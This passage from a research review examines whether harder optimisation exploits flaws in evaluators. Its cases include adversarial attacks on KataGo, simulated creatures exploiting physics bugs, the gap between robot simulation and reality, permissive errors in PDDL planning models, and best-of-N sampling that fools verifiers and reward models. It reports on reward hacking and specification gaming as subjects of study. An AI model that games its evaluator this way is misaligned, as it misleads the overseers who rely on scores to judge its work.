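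The other defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and its developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players, but an attacker adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks weren't the cause of the weakness and that self-play training was a more likely cause. They also cite a network combining the two designs, which did better on a set of ring positions but was still vulnerable.

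*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the defences did increase the training needed to find a new attack, compared with the undefended program. Even so, the attack that beat the May 2024 version used only about 9% as much computing power as KataGo's whole training. Defending against any single known attack took comparatively little computing power, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually produce a secure program. In their own nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

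Search helped much more against some of the new attacks than against others. One attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version when KataGo used 512 visits, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Another attacker, which didn't rely on rings, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but also did much worse when KataGo used more visits.

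As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues also gave each defended program more visits and measured how quickly its results improved against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. Its results improved much more slowly against the strongest attackers. Matches between copies of the same program, like those that measured Stockfish's gains from depth, can therefore greatly overstate how well extra search protects a program from an opponent trained to find its errors.

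## Does harder optimisation exploit simulators more? Evidence from robotics

The Atari search used an exact copy of the game, so only its estimates of later rewards could be wrong. A robot simulator only approximates real physics, and every simulated step can add an error. Designers also search much harder in simulation than they could on a real robot, because simulated runs use few resources and can't damage the robot.

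### Creatures that got free energy from bad physics

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from connected blocks. His program scored how well each creature swam, walked or jumped, and bred the next generation from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that some swimmers reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts.

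The error was in how the simulator moved time forward. It used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each short time step. This works well for slow movements and badly for fast ones. A textbook example is a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, whose energy should never change. If the weight bounces f times per second and each step lasts h seconds, Euler's method multiplies the energy at every step by

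1 + (2πfh)²

With time steps of 0.01 seconds, a bouncing weight's energy grows by 0.4% per step if it bounces once per second and by 39% if it bounces ten times per second. In a simulator with this error, fast twitching creates energy from nothing.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search ended up with robots with only a few cells. During a long step, the lowest cells could sink into the floor before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, and the robots moved across the ground by vibrating.

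Robert Feldt's 1997 program evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and rewarded low forces on the plane and pilot. Some controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and earned a perfect score. Feldt had expected the search to take many generations, but controllers with suspiciously good scores appeared almost immediately. On measure (a), the search found the flaw before it found a true solution.

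Like the anecdotes about AlphaEvolve, these stories show that exploitation happens, but they don't show that it grows with effort. They are also a biased sample, because Lehman and colleagues picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and people had little reason to submit an uneventful run. Even these cases include successes. After Sims fixed the errors, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

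### Noise, and a few tests on the real robot

The reality gap can also make a controller fail when the simulator has no outright bugs. In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey suggested training in a simple simulator that adds random noise to the robot's sensors and motors. *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment* (Muratore, Treede and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as keeping the controller from relying on small details.

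For example, suppose a trick works only if a joint is within a tenth of a degree of the right angle. If the simulator adds noise to the angle with a standard deviation of one degree, the trick works about 8% of the time. An ordinary gait that tolerates errors of three degrees still works 99.7% of the time, so the search will select it instead. Noise helps much less with consistent errors, such as a simulated floor that is always too slippery.

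Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux tried to find out where the simulator was wrong. Their transferability approach runs some of the simulated behaviours on the real robot and trains a second program to predict how accurate the simulator will be for other behaviours. It then searches for candidates with both a high simulated score and a high predicted accuracy. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, argue that predicting the simulator's accuracy is easier than correcting the simulator, especially with only about 20 real tests to learn from.

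For the best four-legged robot gait found using simulation alone, the real and simulated scores differed by more than 100%. The difference was less than 10% for high-scoring gaits found with the transferability approach. These figures measure how well the simulator predicted each gait's score, not how fast the robot walked. They also compare two kinds of search rather than different amounts of the same search.

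Mouret's group also found that a large search in a very inaccurate simulator can be useful. They generated thousands of gaits for a simulated six-legged robot, then damaged the real one. For every kind of damage they tried, about a dozen tests on the damaged robot were enough to find a gait that worked well.

### More optimisation, worse robots

*Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software* (Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues, 2016) tested how different amounts of optimisation affected the performance of real robots. Twenty small wheeled robots had four minutes to gather on one of two black circles, and their score was the share of robots on the fuller circle at the end. An evolutionary program designed the neural network that controlled them. In each iteration, it tested 100 networks ten times each in simulation, kept the best 20, and replaced the rest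 with randomly altered copies of those 20.

The researchers ran this program 30 times, for 256 iterations each. They saved the best network after 4, 16, 64 and 256 iterations, and tested each one once in simulation and once on the robots. Between iterations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell in reality, and both changes were statistically significant. The simulator and the design method stayed the same while the search grew from 64,000 simulated runs to 256,000, so the extra search made real performance worse, which is measure (c).

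Birattari and colleagues call this "overdesign", by analogy with overfitting in machine learning, and suggest stopping the search early. They describe the result as preliminary because it comes from one design method and one task. The experiment also has only four measurements, too few to locate the turning point precisely.

*Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021), a larger study from the same laboratory, compared search methods on five tasks. Each method had the same simulator and the same number of simulated runs. All the methods that evolved neural networks did well in simulation. On real robots, they did at best slightly better than a program that moved the robots at random, even though the simulator included noise of the kind Jakobi recommended.

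The random program scored about the same in simulation and reality. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that the other programs scored lower in reality because they had been optimised against it. However, random movement may depend less on what the simulator got wrong. For example, the simulated robots slid past each other and along walls where real robots got stuck, and this error matters more for a program that makes robots gather.

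The advanced methods had no real advantage over the simple one even in simulation, so this study doesn't show that a better optimiser exploits a simulator more. Restricting the search did help. A method called Chocolate, which builds controllers from a small set of ready-made behaviours such as "stop" and "move towards light", lost much less performance between simulation and reality, and beat all the neural networks in reality.

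### Training on many simulators at once

Domain randomisation trains a policy on many versions of the simulator with different masses, friction or delays, so a policy that depends on one version's errors will do badly in others.

Muratore and colleagues use this idea to decide when to stop training. Let J(θ, ξ) be the total reward that policy θ earns in a simulator with settings ξ. They define the simulation optimization bias of a candidate policy θ<sub>c</sub> as

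G(θ<sub>c</sub>) = max<sub>θ</sub> E[J(θ, ξ)] − E[J(θ<sub>c</sub>, ξ)]

where E is the average over all plausible simulators. This is a form of regret: the average reward lost by using the candidate instead of the best possible policy.

The method can't test infinitely many simulators, so it estimates both averages from n sampled ones. On average, this overstates a given candidate's bias, because the best policy for those n simulators also benefits from their quirks, which is overestimation bias again.

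On average, the overstatement shrinks or stays the same as n grows. Leaving out each of n + 1 simulators in turn gives n + 1 groups of n. A policy's average score over all the simulators equals the average of its group averages. Picking the best policy separately for each group gives an average at least as high as using one policy for every group. The best score on n + 1 simulators is therefore, on average, no higher than the best score on n.

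As an invented example, suppose floors are equally likely to be slippery or rough. One gait scores 10 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, a second does the reverse, and a cautious gait scores 7 on both. The cautious gait is best overall, and each specialised gait has a bias of 2. If the search picks the gait with the highest average score on the sampled simulators, the results are:

| Simulators sampled | Average score of the chosen gait in training | Average bias of the chosen gait |
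|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 7.63 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 7.03 | 0.08 |

The training score becomes more accurate overall as simulators are added. The actual bias can still rise from one row to the next, because a sample with three slippery floors and one rough one makes a specialised gait look best. With 20 simulators, the bias is close to zero.

To apply the stopping rule, the program first trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators. It then samples several new sets and trains the candidate further on each, producing reference policies. If these do much better than the candidate on their own sets, the candidate depends too heavily on the set it was trained on. The program calculates an upper confidence limit for the average difference in performance and stops if that limit is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it starts again with more simulators.

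Muratore and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that balances a ball on a plate. In a different physics engine, policies trained with domain randomisation kept their performance better than one trained on a single simulator. The test varied the evaluator but not the strength of the search, so it can't show whether harder optimisation exploits simulators more. The guarantee also covers only simulators like the sampled ones. If limbs are wrongly modelled as rigid in every version, sampling more versions won't reveal the mistake.

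### Models learned from data

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns its own simulator. It records how the robot responds to commands, trains a neural network to predict those responses, uses the network's predictions to improve a policy, and then collects more data with the new policy. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, tracked a simulated swimming robot's predicted performance and its real performance, meaning its performance in the original physics simulator. With a single network, predicted performance had risen and real performance had fallen by the end of each round of optimisation.

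As with the Atari players, optimisation had moved the policy towards situations with little training data. Testing on held-out examples, the usual safeguard in machine learning, doesn't solve this because the same flawed model still predicts what happens next.

The remedy was to train several models on the same data and pick one at random for each simulated step. After every five updates, the program checked what share of the models predicted an improvement, and ended the round soon after that share fell below 70%. Results improved as the number of models rose from one to five, ten and 20.

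Kurutach and colleagues found that stopping according to real performance was too cautious, because it left too little room for exploration and produced a worse model. When a policy exploits an error and then runs in the real environment, it collects the data needed to correct that error. Some exploitation during training can therefore be useful, provided the program keeps collecting real data.

Later results are mixed. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tried nine settings on a pendulum task, and in some the policy scored highly in the model but close to zero in the true environment. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) kept its simulated runs short and found no exploitation when it compared returns in the model with those in the true environment. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one task.

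*Model-based Policy Optimization with Unsupervised Model Adaptation* (2020) varied the amount of optimisation by changing the number of policy updates per real step. More updates slightly lowered the performance of the method from *When to Trust Your Model*, but hardly affected a version that also adapted the model. A decline doesn't always mean that the policy is exploiting the model's errors. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that longer simulated runs lowered returns even when the model was perfect.

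### Exact physics and a learned score

A robot planner can also exploit errors in its goal. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tests a planner that has exact physics but a score learned from comparisons between pairs of short clips. At each step, a policy trained to imitate earlier data proposes a plan, and the planner makes 256 variations of it. The planner scores them all, averages their actions with more weight on the higher-scoring plans, and executes the first action of that average. Harder search puts more of the weight on the top-scoring plans.

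The table shows true returns, which the planner saw only in the last column. The first two tasks are running and hopping. The synthetic comparisons came from a program that made occasional mistakes.

| Task and source of the score | Copied policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, crowd workers' comparisons | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
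| Hopper, crowd workers' comparisons | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic comparisons | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human comparisons | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic comparisons | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search did worse than gentle search in every row, but the Hopper result isn't clear evidence of exploitation. Harder search lowered Hopper's return even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and missed later falls. On a fifth task, opening a window, search helped throughout. Over the full range of search strengths, performance rose and then fell for the two walking robots, but got worse from the start on the drawer and plate tasks. A single planner therefore produced the patterns that all three views predict.

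The human comparisons of the drawer clips gave the most accurate score on held-out pairs (97%) but the worst planning. With hard search, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. Bakshi and Bose trace this to the 55 of 300 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. The planner mostly chooses between similar plans, so it needed the order of those close pairs. When they ranked all 300 pairs by true return instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.

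They also prove a limit on the damage. If the scorer's errors across N plans have a standard deviation of σ and the planner spreads its choice evenly over the k highest-scoring plans, the true gain falls short of the predicted gain by at most

σ√(N/k − 1)

The limit is 16σ for the single best of 256 plans, compared with about 3.3σ if the errors are independent and normal. Spreading the choice over the best 64 plans lowers the 16σ limit to 1.7σ.

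Errors in the physics lowered scores less in this study. When the planner used a learned model of the physics with the true reward, hard search scored 688 on Half-Cheetah and 1,013 on the drawer. Both scores are lower than with exact physics but well above the copied policy's.

More comparisons helped on the drawer task but not on the plate task. With 2,000 synthetic comparisons, harder search raised the drawer return from 899 to 948 but lowered the plate return from 977 to 319. Hard search also did better on the drawer task when half of the 500 comparisons came from the planner's own attempts, scoring 834 instead of 504.

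### Choosing among a robot model's actions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N with one of these models on 60 simulated cases, ten times each. The model proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A verifier simulated five steps of each and scored its safety and progress. The robot executed the highest-scoring sequence, then the process repeated.

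The study gave the verifier one of three faults: noise of 10 centimetres in predicted object positions, a simulated arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly. The task itself kept the correct physics. Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking a safety rule.

| Cases and verifier | Change in N | Safe completion | Runs that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
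| All 60 cases, accurate verifier | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 49.8% | 10.3% to 4.5% |
| All 60 cases, average of the three faulty verifiers | 1 to 75 | 43.8% to 47.0% | 10.3% to 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 to 75 | 82% to 70% | 10% to 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too responsive | 30 to 50 | 34% to 14% | 4% to 16% |
| Handing over a soda can, noisy positions | 5 to 75 | 50% to 10% | 0% to 0% |

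Across all the cases, search with a faulty verifier still helped slightly. It improved safe completion about half as much as search with an accurate verifier did, but reduced safety violations only a fifth as much.

The last three rows are weaker evidence because Khattar and colleagues chose them after seeing the results. The fall from 82% to 70% is from 41 successes to 35 in 50 runs, which could easily be chance. With 18 runs per case instead of ten, safe completion still fell from 77% to 64%, while it stayed above 80% with the accurate verifier. But the verifier's predicted scores also fell over this range, so the robot wasn't simply choosing actions with higher predicted scores and lower true quality. It did do that in a frying pan task, where the predicted score rose from 0.12 to 0.20 as N went from 5 to 75, while the accurate score of the same actions fell from just above zero to just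 below it.

Another test reused saved decisions from the runs with noisy positions, so that only the number of candidates (N) changed. It chose the action with the most progress among those the verifier predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Some of this increase may come from how the study counted. It left out decisions in which no action looked safe, which removed 268 decisions with five candidates and none with 75. The decisions added at 75 candidates may have been unusually dangerous.

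Sometimes taking other high-scoring actions, instead of always the top-scoring one, reduced the damage from the two faulty arm models. With 75 candidates, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for the weak arm and from 47.8% to 52.2% for the overly responsive one, at the best settings tried. Both results are slightly higher than the 49.8% from always taking the accurate verifier's top choice. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they could also be real, because even the accurate verifier evaluated only five steps ahead, so its top-scoring action wasn't always best for the whole task.

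## Does a better planner find the errors in its model of the task? Evidence from automated planning

An automated planner's domain model lists each action's exact preconditions and effects. Most planners read these lists in a standard format called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). Because the lists are exact, errors in them are usually all-or-nothing, whereas many errors in a robot simulator are matters of degree, such as slightly too much friction.

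An error in the lists can permit too much or forbid too much:

| Part of the action | Permissive error | Restrictive error |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | One is missing | There is one too many |
| Facts it adds | There is one too many | One is missing |
| Facts it deletes | One is missing | There is one too many |

(The table assumes that preconditions only require facts to be true. If an action can also require a fact to be false, a wrong effect can permit too much or forbid too much.)

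Search can exploit only permissive errors, which allow actions that should be forbidden, because restrictive errors never make an invalid plan look valid. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) found both kinds of error in domain models that a neural network had learned from examples. The permissive errors led to plans with impossible steps, and the restrictive ones often left the planner with no plan.

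### The shortest plan can be the false one

Suppose a delivery robot is at a customer's door and has to fetch a parcel from the depot. The shortest plan that works is drive, load, drive, unload. "Load" should require the robot to be at the depot, but the model omits this precondition by mistake. The plan "load, unload" is therefore also valid in the model, although the robot never goes to the depot.

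Suppose also that the planner has five choices at every step. Breadth-first search tests every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on. There are 30 plans of up to two steps (5 + 25) and 780 of up to four (5 + 25 + 125 + 625). The planner finds the false plan within 30 attempts and the true one within 780, so it finds the flaw first on measure (a).

A planner that guarantees the shortest plan must return the false one here, however long it runs, but a less thorough planner might not. Depth-first search, for example, follows one sequence of actions as far as it can before trying another. If it always tries "drive" before "load" and "load" before "unload", and skips situations it has already seen, it will drive to the depot, load the parcel, drive back and unload it. It avoids the false plan only by luck, because with "drive" last it would return "load, unload". Choosing actions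 at random is no safer, since a random sequence begins with the false plan one time in 25 and with the true plan one time in 625.

Some planners return the first plan they find and then keep looking for shorter ones until time runs out. With the lucky order, such a planner would find the true plan first and later replace it with the false one, so more search would make the result worse.

A planner that guarantees the shortest plan avoids the model's errors when every false plan is longer than the shortest true one. Suppose the model describes "load" correctly, but an error elsewhere allows a six-step plan in which a neighbour's drone brings the parcel. If the shortest true plan has four steps, this planner will return it, and only a planner without that guarantee can return the drone plan.

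More generally, if all of a model's errors are permissive, every true plan is still valid in the model, so the model's shortest plan can't be longer than the shortest true plan. If it is shorter, it must be false. If a restrictive error also rules out all the true plans, any plan that a planner finds will be false.

Plans that allow for errors in the model can be much longer. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) deals with models whose authors know which preconditions and effects are in doubt, and measures a plan's robustness, which is the probability that it works given those doubts. In one satellite problem, the planner needed 37 actions for a robustness of 0.5 and 53 for 0.6, because it prepared extra instruments in case some didn't work. The planner ignored the cost of actions and often used more actions than necessary, so the real difference may be smaller.

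### Errors that lie beyond the goal

Engineers often test a domain model with a model checker, a program that looks for any sequence of actions that breaks a safety rule. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) argues that many of these sequences don't matter, because they never reach the goal and no planner would return them. In one of its examples, a microwave oven goes into an error state if it starts with the door open. That sequence doesn't heat anything, so a planner with the goal of heating food will close the door first.

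Their method blocks all actions once the goal is reached, then uses the model checker to search for a sequence that breaks the rule and reaches the goal. If there isn't one, every plan for that goal is safe.

Shrinah and Eder tried this on a standard planning problem about cave diving. Each swim between locations uses a tank of oxygen, and so does each photo. The safety rule forbids a diver to be inside the cave, away from the entrance, without oxygen. An ordinary check finds that a diver with one tank can swim in and run out of oxygen. But when the goal is to take a photo and return to the surface, the new method finds no unsafe plan.

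When the goal is only to take the photo, the method finds a plan in which the diver prepares two tanks, enters the water, swims in, takes the photo and drowns. No shorter plan gets the photo, so a planner guaranteed to find a shortest plan could well choose this one. Each action is described correctly, and the flaw is in the goal.

In an artificial model, Shrinah and Eder put the goal at level 14 and moved an error from level 1 to level 31. A plan could reach the error when it was closer than the goal, but not when it was further away. An error beyond the goal is therefore harmless for that task, but it may matter for another, so engineers have to repeat the check for each goal. Shrinah and Eder limit their results to planners that don't add unnecessary steps, because a planner that does could reach an error that a better planner never would.

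### Using false plans to repair the model

A false plan also shows where a model is wrong. *Told You That Will Not Work* (Lin, Grastien and colleagues, 2025) uses as test cases negative plans, which pass in the model but fail in reality, and positive plans, which work in reality but fail in the model. Its program looks for the smallest set of changes to the model that makes every positive plan pass and every negative plan fail at the right step.

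For each plan with the wrong result, the program lists possible changes to the model, at least one of which is needed. It picks the smallest set that includes a change from every list, tests it, and adds new lists until every plan gives the right result. There are usually several ways to change the model to block a false plan. To block "load, unload", the program could require the robot to be at the depot before loading, or to be carrying the parcel already. Adding the true plan as a test case rules out the second repair.

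Lin and colleagues damaged 15 standard domain models with random errors of both kinds, then used a planner to find plans that worked in the original or the damaged version, but not both. On average, their program fixed 44% of the errors. An earlier method, from Lin, Grastien and Bercher's *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, uses only positive plans and fixed 26%. About two-thirds of each method's changes were correct.

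The difference was larger on three handmade examples. In one, the model wrongly let a robot hand pick up a block that had other blocks on top of it. The new method fixed every error in all three. The old method found nothing to fix in two of them, because those models' only errors were allowing actions that should be impossible, so they still accepted every valid plan.

Comparing a model with past observations can also miss permissive errors, because nobody may have tried the action that the model wrongly allows. *STRIPS-WM* (2026), which learns domain models from images, notes that a model can match every observed change and still accept plans that fail.

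A planner that finds false plans quickly can therefore be useful during development, much as AI provers exposed wrong statements in Lean. But someone has to run or simulate each plan and report which step failed.

### When a language model writes the domain model

Writing a domain model takes expertise, so researchers have tried giving the job to language models. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, had GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-Chat write domain models for 30 kinds of drone task, with 270 problems in total. Using the domain models written with the best prompts, an ordinary planner found a plan for 95% of the problems.

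Many of those plans could still be wrong, so the study tested plans from the generated models in the correct models, and correct plans in the generated models. The plans from the generated models worked less often, which suggests that permissive errors caused more failures than restrictive ones. Search may be part of the reason, because the planner chooses its own plan in a generated model and may choose one that depends on an error.

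Prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised the share of solved problems by about 16%, but slightly lowered the share of plans that worked in the correct model. So the number of problems a planner can solve is a poor measure of a domain model's quality.

*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues, 2026) also tested plans in both directions, using up to 100 plans per problem, and averaged the two pass rates. GPT-5 mini wrote 20 models for each of eight domains. Without feedback, the average score was 54%, and 17 of the 160 models scored 100%. With the best kind of feedback for each measure, the average rose to 72% and the number of models scoring 100% rose to 35.

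In some versions of the study, a program searched for better domain models by trying different feedback messages. It stopped when a model accepted every example of a correct plan, a test that can't detect permissive errors. With the fullest feedback, GPT-5 nano's models of a checkers task scored 50% with almost no variation over 20 runs. The most likely explanation is that these models accepted every correct plan but generated only incorrect ones, although models that rejected every correct plan and generated only correct ones would get the same score.

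Language models have also been poor at spotting such errors. In *Text2World* (2025), a language model judged whether generated domain models contained errors of meaning, and was right 55% of the time. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when language models were tested on describing planning problems in PDDL, more than 96% of their output was well-formed but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. Today's best models are much stronger than those in these studies and probably make fewer mistakes.

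Changing how a language model produces the PDDL can greatly increase the share of correct plans. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026), only 0.1% of plans were right when the language model wrote PDDL directly. When it first listed the actions, their durations and their order, and ordinary code turned the list into PDDL, 79.3% were right. According to the study, if the language model leaves out a link between actions when writing PDDL directly, the planner may still find a plan that skips necessary work.

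Permissive errors also matter less when an agent can safely try again. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) compared cautious agents with bolder ones that assumed unseen connections existed. The bolder agents had three to five times as many failed attempts per problem, but in three of four comparisons they solved about as many problems as the cautious agents.

Huang and colleagues and Oswald and colleagues each used one planner throughout, so neither study shows whether a stronger planner would produce more false plans from the same models. The closest tests use learned dynamics models. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) found that a larger search exploits the model's errors once those errors are large. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found that six of 13 planning set-ups seldom replaced a working plan with a false one.

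### Looking less far ahead when data is limited

In the parcel example, each action either works or doesn't. Other planners use data to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each situation, and random error makes some of these estimates too high and others too low. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that such a planner can do better by looking less far ahead than the task calls for.

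The planning horizon depends on γ, the discount factor for delayed rewards. A planner looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is two steps if γ is 0.5 and a hundred if it is 0.99. The task has its own discount factor, γ<sub>eval</sub>, for measuring results, but the planner can use a smaller one.

Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the planner loses compared with the best possible policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is no more than

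R(γ<sub>eval</sub> − γ) / [(1 − γ<sub>eval</sub>)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SAP/δ) / 2n]

Here R is the largest possible reward for one step, S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of observations of each action in each situation. P is the number of policies that could be best at the planner's horizon, depending on how the world works. The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards, and it is zero when γ equals γ<sub>eval</sub>. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. This loss falls with more data and rises with a longer horizon.

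P also rises with the horizon. If the planner considers only the next reward, a single policy is best (unless there are ties), because what happens afterwards doesn't matter. With ten situations and two actions, a long enough horizon raises P to at least 256, out of 1,024 possible policies. A planner with more policies to choose from has more chances to pick one that the model overrates, just as best-of-N does with more answers.

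The trade-off is easier to see if H stands for the planner's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), H<sub>eval</sub> for the task's horizon, and c for the square root in the formula. The limit then becomes

R(H<sub>eval</sub> − H + 2cH²)

A longer horizon reduces the first term of the limit in proportion to H but increases the second in proportion to H². If P stays fixed, the limit is lowest when H is 1/(4c), so doubling the best horizon takes four times as much data. The formula is much too cautious to use directly. In a problem with ten situations and two actions, allowing for all 1,024 policies and with δ at 0.05, the best horizon under the formula reaches ten steps only after about 11,000 observations of each action in each situation.

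Far less data was enough in practice. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of that size, with γ<sub>eval</sub> at 0.99, and estimated a model of each from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The best γ for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of two or three steps instead of a hundred, and rose with the amount of data. In a similar experiment, as the horizon grew, the planner's results kept improving in its own model but improved and then got worse in the real problem.

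Looking further ahead improved the planner's results up to a point and then made them worse. But the planner found the best policy for its horizon every time, so the experiment doesn't show that a less thorough search would have done better.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Monte Carlo tree search on RockSample, a standard planning problem. The simulator was accurate, so the errors came from limited sampling. An intermediate search depth always did best, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

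A developer can choose the horizon by holding back some of the data, planning with the rest, and testing each policy on a model built from the held-back part. On the random problems, this did almost as well as the best fixed horizon at each amount of data.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, extended the analysis to agents that can't observe everything. Their limit on the loss also depends on how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. If the actions have no effect, as when today's product recommendation doesn't change what tomorrow's customer wants, the agent loses nothing by looking only one step ahead. In 10,000 random problems, agents that could tell fewer situations apart tended to need shorter horizons.

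Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The longest horizon did best when the sensors were perfect, but a shorter one could do better when they were slightly noisy. These agents learned directly from the simulation without planning in a model, so this experiment doesn't test whether planning exploits a model's errors.

### Pathfinding in computer games

*Thinking Too Much* (Luštrek and Bulitko) studies game characters finding their way across a map. The character searches up to d moves ahead, estimates the remaining distance from each square at the edge of that area, and walks to the most promising one. The estimate assumes that there are no obstacles, which is a deliberate permissive error. When a search shows that the estimate for the current square was too low, the program raises it.

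They tested 1,000 routes on five maps from a commercial game, with search depths from one to ten. On 92.8% of the routes, at least one of the nine increases in depth made the character's path longer. But if the ten path lengths had been in random order, this would have happened on almost every route, and an average of 4.5 increases per route would have made the path longer. The actual average was about 2.4, or roughly a quarter of the increases.

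When Luštrek and Bulitko tested single squares instead of whole routes, only 3.9% of squares had a depth at which the character chose correctly and would have chosen wrongly by looking one move further. They changed the experiment in several ways to find out why whole routes did so much worse:

| Version of the experiment | Routes on which at least one increase in depth led to a higher share of wrong moves |
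|---|---|
| Standard program | 93.7% |
| Wrong moves counted using the original estimates | 70.4% |
| New search after every move | 34.7% |
| Same squares tested at every depth, using the original estimates | 23.2% |
| Estimates too high instead of too low | 86.1% |

Much of the effect came from how the program used its searches. Characters with a shallow search revisit squares more often, so they benefit more from the raised estimates. The standard program also takes d moves before searching again, which wastes much of the advantage of a deep search. Searching after every move made paths 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above one. However, at depth ten, the program examined about 11 times as many squares per move.

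Luštrek and Bulitko also suggest that deeper search exploits errors in the estimates. The program chooses squares with low estimates, and its errors are all on the low side, so a search that considers more squares is more likely to choose one with a large error. To test this, they made the estimates too high by the same amount. Looking further ahead still often led to more mistakes. The share of affected routes fell only slightly, and the share with four or more harmful increases rose from 27% to 51%. But the routes were four to seven times shorter and nearly optimal, so even a few extra wrong moves at one depth could count as a harmful increase.

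## Does drawing more samples from a language model find wrong answers that pass?

A planner needs a domain model before it can search, but a developer can search with a language model by asking it the same question a thousand times and using an evaluator to pick the best answer. The evaluator is usually a set of tests or a second model trained to recognise good answers.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI published an early study of the second kind, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school maths problems. They had one model write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each solution by whether its final answer was right. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict those marks. On new problems, the first model wrote many solutions and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct.

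With six-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until the pool reached about 400 solutions, then began to fall. This is a decline in measure (c), the true quality of the chosen candidate. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that very large pools contain solutions that fool the verifier. They used 100 solutions in most of their tests because that gave most of the benefit.

The verifier may have been fairly easy to fool. Its training labels didn't take the reasoning into account, so it learned to approve some solutions that reached the right answer by faulty steps. A small verifier paired with a large model that wrote the solutions also did much better than a large verifier paired with a small one, so the verifier may have relied on rough cues as well.

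### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how answer quality changes as N grows in best-of-N sampling. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers. They then picked the answers that a small model scored highest and treated the large model's score as the truth.

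The true score rose and then fell. Measured from the score of an average answer, it closely followed

d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the chosen answers from the model's usual ones. Its square is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, though Wahi notes that the expression under the root is strictly an upper limit on that divergence. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the evaluator's errors offset that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also held for pools of up to 60,000.

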